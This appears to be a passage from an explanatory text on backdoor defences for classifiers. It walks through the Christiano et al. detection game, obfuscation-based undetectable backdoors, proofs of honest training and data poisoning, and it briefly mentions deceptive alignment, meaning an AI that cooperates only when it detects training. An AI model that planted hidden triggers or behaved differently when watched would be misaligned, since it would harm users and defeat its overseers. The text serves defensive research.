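Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender who has the whole model can recognise a triggered input when it arrives. They define a game for a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
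2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$. It must give a different answer from $f$ at $x^*$, but may differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability one half, and has to accept or reject.

Here the trigger is a complete input, not a pattern that the attacker adds to one. The defender can draw more inputs from the distribution, but the only labels available for them come from the suspect function.

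The random trigger prevents the attacker from making the two cases look alike. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 at a single input and 0 elsewhere. An attacker who knew $x^*$ in advance could choose an $f$ that answers 1 at $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that answers 1 at some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that answers 1 at one input, and an unrelated random input, and could only guess which case it was.

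The defender in this game only has to recognise that an answer is wrong. When there are two possible answers, that is enough to correct it, because the other one must be right. With ten classes, rejecting "speed limit" would still leave nine. The defender also doesn't produce a clean model, so a bank would need another way to decide an application when the defender rejects the model's answer.

### Learning from the suspect function

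With unlimited computing power, the defender can use the following strategy:

1. Draw slightly fewer than $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, labelled by the suspect function.
2. Predict the label of the input in question from these examples alone.
3. Repeat with fresh samples and take a majority vote.
4. Reject if the vote contradicts the suspect function's answer.

This works because $f$ and $f^*$ differ so rarely that at least 80% of the samples contain no input on which they differ, so the predictions from those samples depend only on clean labels. If the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor changes one answer in 100,000, each sample has about 20,000 examples, and with enough votes the defender wins at least 99.85% of the time. If the backdoor changes one answer in 1,000, each sample has only about 200 examples, and the guarantee falls to 85%.

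In general, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible chance of winning is

$$\max\bigl(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win reliably only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. Otherwise the attacker can choose $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way, label them at random and flip the label of one. As with the coin-flip labels, the other labels contain no information about the flipped one.

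For a network with a VC dimension in the millions, the guarantee covers only backdoors that change far fewer than one in a million answers. The signature backdoor is easily rare enough to be covered. But the prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, so the result doesn't give the bank a practical defence.

### Circuits and decision trees

If an efficient method can learn a class of functions from examples, the defender can use it in the voting strategy and win efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general programs, represented as Boolean circuits (networks of simple logical operations) whose size is at most polynomial in the length of the input. They assume that one-way functions exist, and that so does indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides every difference between programs that behave identically.

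The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin flips to anyone without its secret key, and obfuscates it to get $f$. To make $f^*$, the attacker "punctures" the key at $x^*$. The punctured key still gives the right answer for every other input but reveals nothing about the answer at $x^*$. The attacker then writes the wrong answer for $x^*$ into the program and obfuscates the result.

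The defender can't tell $f$ from $f^*$ because both are hard to distinguish from a third program, which has the punctured key and the right answer for $x^*$ written in. The third program behaves exactly like $f$, so obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable. It differs from $f^*$ only in its answer for $x^*$, the one input $f^*$ gets wrong. Without the full key, either answer looks equally likely to be right, so the defender does hardly better than guessing.

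A bank is unlikely to buy an obfuscated pseudorandom function, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect ordinary training to produce one. They find it more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in the looser sense of being hard to understand. They also point out that a defender with the original key would easily catch the trigger, so knowing how a model was made can help when the finished model alone is not enough.

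Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf with the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to count the bits the tree checks for a given input, and reject the input if there are too many.

Suppose the clean tree has 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes at most one answer in $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. If the two trees give different answers on $x^*$, with the clean tree checking $a$ of its bits and the backdoored tree checking $b$, they also disagree on every input that matches $x^*$ on those bits. These make up at least one input in $2^{a+b}$, so $a+b$ must be at least 40. But the chance that the clean tree checks 20 or more bits of a random input is at most $1{,}000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%. The backdoored tree therefore almost always checks more than 20 bits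 of $x^*$. Rejecting an input when the tree checks 20 or more of its bits gives the right decision at least 99.9% of the time and takes no longer than running the tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its answer. A similar check for logical formulas might test for steps that behave unusually on the trigger, much as pruning targets units that are inactive on clean data. Thomas Read found a formula that would defeat a simple version of this check. Its backdoor changes the answer on only one input, but at every step, each combination of values the step can receive occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs.

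Christiano and colleagues are interested in the game because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when there are signs that it is in training. In that case, the trigger need not be random. Defences that learn a new function from the old one's answers are also less convincing, because a similar learning process would have caused the problem. This is one reason they hope for more mechanistic defences.

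### Comparison with secure mitigation

The game and the mitigators of Goldwasser and colleagues make almost opposite assumptions.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input of interest | chance | the attacker |
| Who chooses the data distribution and true labels | the attacker | nature |
| True labels | match a function in the class exactly | may contain noise |
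| Access to the suspect model | its full description | queries only |
| Correctly labelled examples | none | used by some mitigators |
| Goal | recognise when the answer differs from the clean function's | give an answer that hardly depends on the suspect model and is accurate on average |

Snoogle's customers choose what to put in their applications, so the bank needs protection on inputs an attacker has picked. Secure mitigation provides this, but only for data with the right structure. The game models a narrower threat, where Snoogle must change the decision on a particular application it had no part in choosing.

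### Photographs and text

Photographs and text don't fit the assumptions of the proven mitigators, but the bank could run the global mitigator anyway and measure the new classifier's accuracy on clean data. Low accuracy would show that the method had failed. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that, for some mitigators, one might be able to prove that high accuracy implies the data had the required structure.

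A random self-reduction for photographs would have to turn a picture of a stop sign into several other pictures that each look like a random draw from all photographs. The labels of those pictures would have to determine the label of the original. Familiar image transformations don't do this. Cropping or brightening the picture keeps its label, but the result is still recognisably the same sign, so an attacker could corrupt the model on all such versions. Blending it with a random photograph changes it more, but the result isn't a normal photograph and has no predictable label.

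Text has the same problem. A paraphrase of a film review that mentions Ed Wood would normally keep his name, so a backdoor triggered by the name would still work. Alam and Saalmann's open questions include how well this kind of removal can work in practice and whether a defender could combine it with randomised smoothing.

### Proving that training was honest

Instead of repairing the classifier, the bank could require proof that Snoogle trained it honestly. Alam and Saalmann describe a method that uses a zk-SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a computation was correct. The proof is quick to check and doesn't reveal the computation's private inputs, such as Snoogle's training data. A purchase could work as follows:

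1. The bank and Snoogle agree on the network's architecture and the training algorithm.
2. Snoogle sends a cryptographic fingerprint of its training data, which prevents it from changing the data later.
3. The bank supplies the random numbers for training.
4. Snoogle trains the classifier and sends the weights with a proof that the agreed algorithm produces them from those data and random numbers.
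5. The bank checks the proof.

Snoogle could no longer add a signature check to the finished network, because the agreed algorithm would not have produced those weights. The third step matters because some undetectable backdoors require tampering only with the random numbers. If Snoogle supplied the random numbers itself, it could give a valid proof for a backdoored model.

The bank also has to trust the algorithm it agreed to. If the code contained Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's malicious loss computation, the proof would confirm that Snoogle had run that code faithfully, so the bank would need someone who can check the code.

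If the bank has its own loan records and doesn't want to reveal them, it could use secure two-party computation instead. The bank and Snoogle would train the model together, as if each had given its inputs to a trusted third party, and Snoogle would learn nothing about the records. A protocol that is secure against malicious participants would also prevent Snoogle from departing from the agreed algorithm.

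Both approaches take a lot of computing power, because the cryptography has to cover the whole computation. A network with 11 million weights uses each weight in at least three multiplications per training example, one to make the prediction and two to compute gradients. A hundred passes through 50,000 images therefore take more than $10^{14}$ multiplications. If proving a computation took 1,000 times as long as running it, one hour of training would require six weeks of proving.

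Alam and Saalmann give no figures for the overhead, but they write that current models are so large that more practical work is needed, and that assuming highly efficient cryptography is unrealistic at present. Researchers have started this work. *ServeGuard* (2026) cites 2023 experiments by Garg, Goel and colleagues with zero-knowledge proofs of training, and VeriLoRA, a system for proving that a language model was fine-tuned correctly.

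### Why poisoned data remains a problem

A proof of training shows that the algorithm ran correctly on some dataset, but not that the dataset was clean. Snoogle could add images of stop signs with stickers to the dataset, label them as speed-limit signs, fingerprint the dataset and train honestly on it. Secure two-party computation has the same limit, because it can make participants follow the protocol but can't make them supply true data. Even if every example came from the bank, someone else might have poisoned the bank's records earlier.

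Proofs of training would still remove many of a dishonest trainer's options. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. In this setting, the architecture, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on the secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A proof of training with the bank's own random numbers would help enforce these conditions.

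An attacker who plants a backdoor by training on labelled examples cannot use a rule that is easy to install but infeasible for everyone else to work out. The training procedure learns the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many examples, each marked as triggered or not, can learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way either.

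Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules with secret keys. When the key was a single secret position, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the key was random and the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

A defender would normally get triggered examples only from deliberate testing or after an attack. The theorem also does not cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs themselves to the secret rule. A trainer who supplies the data could do this and still produce a valid proof of training.
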